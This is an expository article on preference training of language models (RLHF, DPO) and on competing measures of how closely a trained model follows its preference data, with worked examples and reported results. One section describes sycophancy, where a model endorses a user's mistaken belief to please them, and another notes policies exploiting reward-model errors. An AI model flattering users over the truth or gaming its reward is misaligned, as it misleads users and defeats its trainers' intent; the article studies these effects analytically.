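# Measuring How Closely a Language Model's Responses Follow Its Preference Training Data

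## Preference data and how models are trained on it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of writing. They then usually train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next and uses records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or another model, preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

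There are several competing measures of how closely a trained model's responses follow its preference data, but none is generally accepted. Comparing them requires some idea of what the data contain and how a model would behave if training on the data worked perfectly.

### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response was preferred. The prompt is usually written $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (the winner), and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). The label is relative, and Lambert stresses that the preferred response need not be correct. Both responses may be right, or both wrong, in which case the pair records only that one was clearer, safer or less wrong than the other. The format is popular because people and models can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good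 answer.

Preference labels can omit how strongly annotators preferred a response and how much they disagreed. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, annotators used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but the reward model trained on their work received only a binary signal. When several people judge a pair, some share $\alpha$ of them prefers the first response, but the dataset's creators may keep only the majority's choice. A response that won 51 votes in 100 can then get the same label as one that won 99. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observe that the vast majority of datasets either use a single rater or release only aggregated labels.

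The label may come from a paid annotator working through a data vendor, a user who clicks on the better of two answers in a chat product, another AI model, or an automatic check, such as one that ranks a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. Human labels are more expensive than the other kinds. Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about half a million dollars, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Responses cost little to generate by comparison, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from this imbalance in choosing which pairs humans should label.

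Many developers avoid the expense by having a model judge the responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt from the Japanese language model itself, scoring them with a separate judge model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The developers discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer responses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using both model and human judgments to produce more than 100,000 pairs for a small model. An in-house reward model scored the writing samples, while people constructed and annotated the pairs on following instructions.

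"Preference" is thus a loose word for what these files contain. The LLM-jp-4 pairs record one judge model's judgments, and only for pairs where it judged the difference to be large, so a model that followed them perfectly would be matching that judge model's judgments.

### From comparisons to scores

To train on comparisons, developers need some assumption about where the labels come from. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, also called its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

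$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that $y_1$ wins the comparison, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ are $e$ raised to the score difference. Equal scores give even odds. A gap of about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, gives the higher-scoring response odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of winning.

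Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions, so scores have no absolute meaning and can't be compared across prompts. The model also rules out circular preferences. If B beats A at 3 to 1 and C beats B at 3 to 1, then C must beat A at 9 to 1. Real labelers' choices need not follow this pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that their labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, expertise and honest disagreement about values, and that the model is useful because it gives a simple training loss, not because it captures all of these influences.

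That loss trains a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing $r_\phi$ for the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

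The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the outcome that occurred. Suppose people choose the first of two responses 75% of the time, and the dataset contains both outcomes in that proportion. A reward model that predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69, and one that predicts 90% has 0.65. Predicting 75% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.56. Minimizing the loss therefore fits the strength of a preference as well as its direction, provided the data still contain the strength. If the dataset records only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two rewards becomes. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking one recorded vote for unanimity.

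### From scores to a trained policy

Researchers borrow the word policy from reinforcement learning for the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before preference training, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. RLHF looks for a policy that scores well on the reward model without moving too far from the reference, and it measures "far" by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses, this comes in two directions:

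$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over responses drawn from $p$, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over responses drawn from $q$. Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they generally give different values because each is most sensitive to a different kind of mismatch. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is large when $p$ often produces responses that $q$ would almost never produce. It is less sensitive to $p$ dropping responses that are common under $q$.

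The RLHF objective uses the direction that averages over the trained policy's own responses:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses the policy generates. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty's weight, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Zhao explains that without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few responses that score highly because of errors in the reward model. In practice, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats.

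On paper the objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$ and a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the maximum lies exactly at $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the regularized optimum: the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's score. As $\beta$ becomes very large the factors approach one another and $\pi^*$ returns to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the responses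 with the highest score.

Computing $Z(x)$ for a real model would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it by solving the formula for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between scores, so the term cancels. What remains depends on the policy alone. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$; this is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

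$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The implicit reward replaces the reward model's score in the earlier loss. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. Because the implicit reward is computed relative to the reference model, the loss measures how far the policy has moved toward the preferred response since training began, rather than whether it now assigns that response the higher probability.

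If the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, there are enough of them, and a model is flexible enough to fit them, then RLHF and DPO have the same target policy, $\pi^*$. Real models can then be compared with $\pi^*$, at least where it can be computed.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Before preference training, the model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People prefer B to A 75% of the time, C to B 75% of the time, and C to A 90% of the time. The odds are therefore 3, 3 and 9 to 1, which fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score $r$ to zero, which makes $e^r$ equal to 1, 3 and 9 for A, B and C.

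At $\beta = 1$, the regularized optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^r$, which is 1, 3 and 9 for the three responses. The products are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and dividing them by their sum, 2.4, gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The multipliers are squared to 1, 9 and 81 at $\beta = 0.5$, and reduced to their square roots, 1, 1.73 and 3, at $\beta = 2$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
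| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $e^{r}$ | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.237 | 0.711 |

People put C first and A last, by wide margins. Yet perfect training at $\beta = 2$ yields a policy that still gives A most often and C least, and at $\beta = 1$ it leaves B and C level. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule, in which $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$:

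$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For C against B at $\beta = 1$, the reference model's ratio of 1 to 3 cancels people's odds of 3 to 1, so the trained policy gives the two responses equal probability. The preference can still be recovered from the policy's implicit rewards, which are −0.88 for A, 0.22 for B and 1.32 for C. Each step up is 1.10, the logarithm of 3, which matches the 3 to 1 odds in the data.

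It may look odd that a perfect learner does not simply answer C every time. The objective explains why. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum earns an average score of 1.24 and pays a KL penalty of 0.36, for a total of 0.88. The untrained reference model earns 0.55 and pays nothing. A policy that always answered C would earn 2.20 but pay 2.30, and would finish below the model that had learned nothing at all. (The penalty of 0.36 is the divergence averaged over the optimum's responses; averaged over the reference model's responses instead, the divergence between the same two distributions is 0.33.)

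How much of this caution remains in practice depends on the value of $\beta$. Index SLM's developers trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which in the example raises the odds to the tenth power and puts C's probability above 0.9999.

### Following the data and answering well

This arithmetic is the same whether or not people preferred the right response. A familiar example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated beliefs or flatters the user at the expense of the truth. Human labelers tend to favor such responses, often in ways that the labeling instructions don't mention. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some sycophantic behaviors grow stronger after RLHF, along with the suggestion that labels favoring agreeable answers are the cause. The evidence doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the learned reward and how much from the optimization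 that follows.

Suppose response A corrects a user's mistaken belief and response C warmly endorses it, with the same preferences as before. A policy trained perfectly at $\beta = 0.5$ endorses the mistake 71% of the time and corrects it 5% of the time. Its answers are bad, even though it fits its preference data as well as any policy can under that objective. Conversely, a model that was good before preference training may keep answering well without learning anything from the pairs. Fit, meaning how closely the policy follows the preference data, therefore has to be measured separately from response quality.

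For the three-response prompt, someone who knew the reference model, $\beta$ and the true preferences could compare a trained policy's three probabilities with the matching row of the table. Real datasets contain only a sample of pairs, usually with one label each, and real models have too many possible responses to list. How can we measure how much of such data a trained model has learned?

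## Why there is no accepted measure

Most machine learning tasks have an obvious measure of success. To score a program that labels photographs, a researcher holds back some labeled photographs and counts how many the program gets right. To score a model that predicts text, the researcher holds back some text and checks how much probability the model gave it. The held-back examples are samples of what the program should produce. Preference data contain no such samples. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that the data instead contain responses from competing models (sometimes the same model twice) and a label for which did better. They judge that preference learning is not yet as conceptually mature as the older tasks.

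### What the comparisons leave open

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would fix its value. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what preference data can identify. For each prompt, and each pair of responses that people actually compared, it is the probability that one beats the other:

$$\text{chance that response 1 beats response 2} = \frac{n_{12}}{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

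Here $n_{12}$ is the share of all records in which response 1 beat response 2 on that prompt, and $n_{21}$ is the share in which response 2 won. The fraction does not depend on how common the pair is in the dataset. In the three-response example, unlimited data would establish the win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, but not how often a model should give each response. Those rates are compatible with a policy that answers C 37.5% of the time and with one that always answers C.

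A measure could instead compare how often the model gives each response with how often that response won, but the share of wins depends on which pairs the dataset's builders chose. If they compare all three pairs equally often, C gets 55% of the wins, B 33% and A 12%. If they draw both responses from the reference model and discard identical draws, two thirds of the comparisons are between A and B. B then gets 53% of the wins and C only 28%, although people prefer C to B by 3 to 1.

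Turning the comparisons into scores doesn't solve this. The data fix the scores for each prompt only up to a constant, so average scores are comparable only between policies scored by the same reward model on the same prompts. A score of 6.3 isn't necessarily good, or better than a 2.1 from a different reward model.

The scores can depend on the choice of pairs if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the nearest Bradley-Terry fit, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Suppose people preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, each 75% of the time. A dataset with equal numbers of all three pairs would give A, B and C equal scores. If the dataset left out the comparison of A with C, the same people would seem to prefer C to A by 9 to 1, when in fact they prefer A.

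Even exact scores would not determine how often a trained model should give each response, because the regularized optimum also depends on β and the reference model, which are part of the training run and not the dataset. Two developers could train perfectly on the same pairs and get one model that answers A 42% of the time and another that answers A 5% of the time. Different combinations of β and preference strength can also produce the same optimum. In the example, the optimum at β = 1 is the same as the one β = 0.5 would produce if people preferred B to A, and C to B, 63% of the time instead of 75%. An evaluator who knows the policy and the reference model, but not β or the true preferences, therefore can't tell whether the model learned the right amount.

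The formula for the optimum also covers only RLHF and DPO. Zhao describes several variants of DPO that change the target. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses instead of letting the gap grow, and SimPO drops the reference model. Even a perfectly trained SimPO model would generally miss the DPO optimum.

The true split of opinion is usually missing too, since most datasets hold one vote per pair or only the majority's choice. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), a variant of DPO, treats strength of preference as a hidden quantity that varies between comparisons, and estimates its distribution from the labels. With thousands of pairs, an evaluator can check whether responses predicted to win 75% of the time do so, but can learn little about any particular pair, because a single vote for C over B is consistent with a true split of either 75% or 55%. Some datasets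 also leave out close calls. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, and kept only the rankings in which neighboring scores were well apart.

A dataset may also hold only two of the vast number of possible responses to a prompt. If people had compared only A with B in the example, the data would not determine C's score. C's share of the optimum at β = 1 would be 6% if people liked it no better than A, and 84% if they preferred it to A by 81 to 1. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), most alignment benchmarks supply responses from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model under test, whereas users see whatever the model generates.

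A model can even fit every pair while mostly giving responses that appear in none of them. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, which nobody compared with the others. A policy could give D 90% of the time and divide the remaining 10% among A, B and C in the same proportions as the optimum at β = 1. Its DPO loss on the pairs would equal the optimum's, because the loss depends only on the ratio of probabilities within each pair. Something similar happens in practice, where DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, according to several findings cited by Chen and colleagues. The lost probability must then go to responses outside the data.

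### Five possible targets

The data don't determine a target, so anyone who measures fit has to choose one. The table lists the main candidates and shows what a perfect fit to each would look like in the three-response example.

| Target | Perfect fit in the example |
|---|---|
| The labels themselves | C more often than B, and B more often than A, in any proportions |
| The regularized optimum (here at β = 1) | A 0.25, B 0.375, C 0.375 |
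| A reference-free distribution, proportional to $e^r$ | A 0.077, B 0.231, C 0.692 |
| The policy people like best | C every time |
| The spread of opinion among people | Each response as often as people rank it first |

Matching the labels is the least demanding standard because it ignores how strong each preference is. The regularized optimum is the target of RLHF and DPO, but it keeps some of the reference model's tendencies. A reference-free distribution removes those tendencies and uses people's odds as the model's odds. If people prefer C to B by 3 to 1, the model gives C three times as often as B. That conversion is a choice, and someone who wanted a sharper policy could just as well square the odds. The policy people like best needs no β and no reference model, but it doesn't allow varied responses.

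Matching the spread of opinion makes most sense for questions on which people reasonably disagree. Pairwise percentages don't determine that spread. The example's 75%, 75% and 90% could come from a population in which 65% of people rank C first, 25% B and 10% A, or from one in which 75% rank C first, 25% B and nobody A.

These targets conflict. A model that reached the regularized optimum at β = 2 would get all three labels backwards. A developer checking whether a training run worked would want the regularized optimum. A company that wants to know whether customers will like the result would find the policy people like best more useful, and may not care about β.

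### What researchers report

Without a standard measure, researchers choose their own evidence of learning. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), who propose another DPO variant called *AMaPO*, use ranking accuracy as their primary measure because they consider win rate expensive and poorly suited to following a model through training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an "agreement rate" between the labels and the order of the model's probabilities, which is much the same as ranking accuracy. The rate was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for the paper's proposed method.

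Imai and colleagues prefer the log-probability margin, which is the log of the policy's probability for the preferred response minus the log of its probability for the rejected one. They regard it as a sign of whether the policy has internalized the preferences in its training data, and note that win rate varies with the judge and with how the model's responses are sampled. Haldar and colleagues compare the model's full ranking of five responses with the target ranking. For reward models, *ABC-Align* (2026) uses accuracy on held-out pairs, the error in the learned reward weights, and the Bradley-Terry loss as a check on the predicted probabilities.

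| Work | Measured on fixed responses | Measured on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | Agreement rate | Win rate |
| Imai and colleagues | Log-probability margin | Win rate against the model before preference training |
| Haldar and colleagues | Rank correlation; how often the model puts the top response first | Win rate against the model before preference training |
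| *ABC-Align* | Pair accuracy, reward error, Bradley-Terry loss | Not applicable, since a reward model writes no responses |

Win rate is the closest thing to a common measure, but win rates from different papers are hard to compare. All four papers that train a policy use AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judges pairs of responses to a set of instructions, but they don't all use the same baseline or the same judge. Results can differ even for the same method. For DPO applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, Deng and colleagues report a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2%, while *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports 24.3%. Differences in training could easily explain the gap, which is one reason a win rate copied from another paper is weak evidence.

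Deng and colleagues take ranking accuracy from Chen and colleagues, who say they do not advocate it as a measure of model quality. Chen and colleagues call the evaluation of preference-trained models "under-specified and multi-dimensional" and ask for concrete evaluations that would measure the success of preference learning more reliably. They also discuss an older benchmark, which plots the reward a policy earns against its divergence from the reference model. This gives a rough idea of how much a model has gained from the preference data for a given amount of change, but they question how well rewards describe success.

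Later proposals have not supplied a standard for fit. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compare training methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. For much of this, a judge model decides whether each response is at least as good as a reference answer. They suggest that an ordinary win rate may mix factual accuracy with style and brevity, which is a good reason to measure these separately. But all five measures describe the responses themselves, so a model could improve on every one without following its preference data more closely. Zhao's checklist for training includes divergence from the reference model, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, accuracy on held-out pairs and the calibration of the reward model, but no rule for combining them into one verdict.

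Zhang and Ranganath, who also co-wrote Chen and colleagues' paper, argue that the right measure already exists. They give a proof that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both what people prefer and how often the model gives each response. They object to ranking accuracy because the pairs it uses may be very unlikely under the model, and the policy that nearly always answers D shows how serious that can be. But the policy that maximizes win rate is the one people like best. In the example, a model that always answers C has a higher win rate against any opponent than the regularized optimum does, at any β. Win rate therefore can't show whether a model has reached that optimum, though it may be the right measure for someone who only wants to know how well people like the responses.

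### Five tests for a candidate measure

Whichever target one prefers, a useful measure of fit should pass five tests.

1. A perfect learner gets the best score. Once someone has chosen a target, no policy should score higher than one that matches it exactly. The log-probability margin fails if the target includes the strength of preferences, because the margin keeps rising as the gap widens. A policy that treats a 51% preference as a near certainty would outscore one that reproduced it.

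2. It reflects what the model generates. A model that answers D nine times in ten should not get full marks for how it divides the tenth answer among A, B and C.

3. It separates the data's effect from what the model already did. If the reference model had given C 69% of the time before preference training, the same figure afterwards would be no evidence of learning. The DPO loss already corrects for this, but other measures need a comparison of the model before and after training. Even that can't show whether the labels caused the change or whether more training on similar text would have done the same.

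4. It can be compared across models. Raw probabilities make this difficult, because a longer response usually has a lower probability whatever its merits. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length is a common remedy, but Chen and colleagues warn that the result may mean little in practice, since it is unclear how to sample responses from the adjusted probabilities. Measures that depend on β or on a particular opponent have their own version of the problem.

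5. It can be computed. The exact regularized optimum is out of reach for a real model, and the spread of opinion requires many votes on the same question. Several simpler measures need the model's probabilities, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide.

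## Checking whether the model ranks the pairs correctly

The simplest check compares the probabilities that a trained model gives to the two responses in a preference pair, so nobody has to judge any new text. The evaluator runs the prompt and each response through the model, which gives a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) in the response, given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers derive three measures from these probabilities, and a model can score perfectly on one and zero on another.

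### Three measures from the same probabilities

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. That happens when training multiplied its probability by a larger factor than it did the rejected response's. The log-probability margin records the size of the difference as well as its direction:

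$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

A positive margin means the model ranks the pair correctly. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) explains that a margin of log 2 means the model gives the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one, and that a margin of −log 2 means it gives the preferred response half the probability.

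In the three-response example, people preferred C to B. The reference model gives C a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.3, and perfect training at β = 2 raises these to 0.211 and 0.366. C's probability more than doubles while B's grows by about a fifth, so the implicit rewards are in the right order. But B is still more likely than C, so the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

| Policy | Margin, C over B | Implicit-reward gap, C over B | Pairs ranked correctly | Implicit rewards in the right order |
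|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −1.10 | 0 | 0 of 3 | none (all tied) |
| Optimum at β = 2 | −0.55 | 1.10 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 2 of 3, one tie | 3 of 3 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models in the last three rows have all learned the same preferences perfectly, yet their ranking accuracy ranges from zero to 100%. At β = 1, accuracy is 100% if a tie counts as correct, as in Chen and colleagues' definition, but 67% if the preferred response must have a strictly higher probability, as Deng and colleagues require.

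Every perfect learner scores 100% on implicit-reward accuracy, but the test is very easy to pass. A policy that raised C from 0.1 to 0.101 and left B unchanged would pass on that pair too. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because developers sample responses from the policy rather than from its ratio to the reference model.

### Response length

Long responses have low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Suppose the rejected response has 20 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each, and the preferred response has 40 tokens at 0.6 each. The preferred response has a higher probability per token, but its total probability is about 700 times lower.

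Real pairs can be far more lopsided. In one that Chen and colleagues reprint from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, a user who has been asking about private-network software says they will check a review site. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The researchers' reference model gave the rejected response $e^{457.6}$ times the probability of the preferred one. No plausible amount of preference training would reverse that ranking, and there seems to be little reason to want it to.

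The usual correction is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. In the first example, this compares 0.5 with 0.6 and reverses the ranking. On the test portion of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts, the models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked about 24% of pairs correctly without the correction and 41% to 45% with it. Uncorrected scores often fall below the 50% that guessing would give because preferred responses are usually longer.

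Whether to correct for length is disputed. Chen and colleagues report both versions, despite their doubts about the corrected one. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the DPO variant of that name, argues that the average log-probability per token is the quantity relevant to generation, and faults DPO's implicit reward for diverging from it. Chen and colleagues' doubts seem justified when the goal is to measure what a model will produce, because models generate from the uncorrected probabilities. But an uncorrected comparison between a paragraph and a two-word response measures little except length. The two versions can also disagree within one paper's definitions. Deng and colleagues treat the sign of the score used in training as equivalent to ordinary ranking accuracy for most methods, but for methods that divide by length, the equivalence fails whenever the two responses differ enough in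 length, as in the 20- and 40-token example.

Developers face the same choice in training. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, describes using the average log-ratio per token in the DPO loss, on the grounds that a summed reward grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length. The developers set β to 5, which for a 50-token response is equivalent to applying the common value of 0.1 to the summed log-ratio. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to its own method significantly hurt results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a judge model assesses responses. The paper's explanation is that the policy then maximizes average reward per token at the expense of total reward. Normalizing also lowers the effective β, so the effect of length is difficult to isolate.

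### Averaging the margins

Length also distorts the average margin over a dataset. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* warns that margins can include extreme values and are sensitive to length and rare tokens. A single pair like the one ending in "You're welcome" would cancel out more than 450 pairs with a margin of 1. Ranking accuracy avoids this problem because it counts each pair once.

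Imai and colleagues found that an average can hide differences between groups of people too. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on PRISM, which has more than 1,500 annotators and includes information about their backgrounds, and on a second dataset covering several cultures. They then grouped annotators by level of education and computed each group's average margin on held-out pairs. Groups that contributed few comparisons tended to have lower margins than the overall average, which mostly reflects the larger groups.

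Their method, MixDPO, replaces DPO's fixed β with a distribution of values that it learns along with the policy. Writing $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference model, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

On PRISM, MixDPO gave a larger margin than DPO, whether comparisons or groups were weighted equally. This may not mean a closer fit. In the three-response example, the margin for C over B is −0.55, 0 or 1.10 depending only on β, even though each policy has learned the preferences perfectly. MixDPO learns its own distribution of β, so it could raise the margin by letting the policy move further from the reference model.

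### Open models against a perfect learner

Chen and colleagues began the study of ranking accuracy in language models by testing more than a dozen open models from 2024 and earlier on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. Most of the preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On the HH-RLHF test set, every model scored between 49% and 53% with the length correction and between 45% and 47% without it. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did about as well as the rest. On one synthetic dataset, most models scored above 80% with the correction.

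Preference training seemed to make little difference. On AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair, Zephyr-7B's length-corrected score was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after it. Tulu 2 7B went from 53.2% to 53.4%.

A low score isn't necessarily a failure, since a perfect learner can rank pairs wrongly too. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy that perfect training would reach. They took the ratio of probabilities at the regularized optimum and counted how often it exceeds 1:

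$$\mathcal{R}^* = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} > 1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and α is again the share of people who prefer $y_w$. They call the result the idealized ranking accuracy. Calculating it requires α, so they used AlpacaFarm, which has four votes per pair. It also requires β, which they didn't know for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest results.

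| Model | Actual, length-corrected | Median ideal, length-corrected | Actual, uncorrected | Median ideal, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The models fall short of the median ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. Every model falls at least 19 points short of even the lowest ideal. Chen and colleagues call this shortfall the alignment gap.

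The true gap is probably smaller, for two reasons. When all four voters agreed, the calculation set α at 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1. But if only 80% of people prefer a response, four voters will all choose it 41% of the time, and the correct odds are then 4 to 1. Overstating the odds makes it easier for the ideal learner to overturn the reference model's ranking. The calculation also assumes that the ideal learner trains on the test pairs. The four models may never have seen those pairs, so part of the gap could come from different training data.

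### How the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong

A second experiment avoids the problem of unfamiliar data. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, three times each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, which is where developers would normally stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

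Their explanation starts from the DPO loss on a single pair. Let c be the reference model's own margin with the sign reversed, so that a positive c means it favors the wrong response. The loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_\theta + c)\big)$. At the start of training the policy is the reference model, so $m_\theta = -c$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. The loss falls as the margin rises. The policy ranks the pair correctly once the margin reaches zero, and substituting $m_\theta = 0$ gives the condition:

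$$\text{the policy ranks the pair correctly} \iff \text{DPO loss on the pair} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

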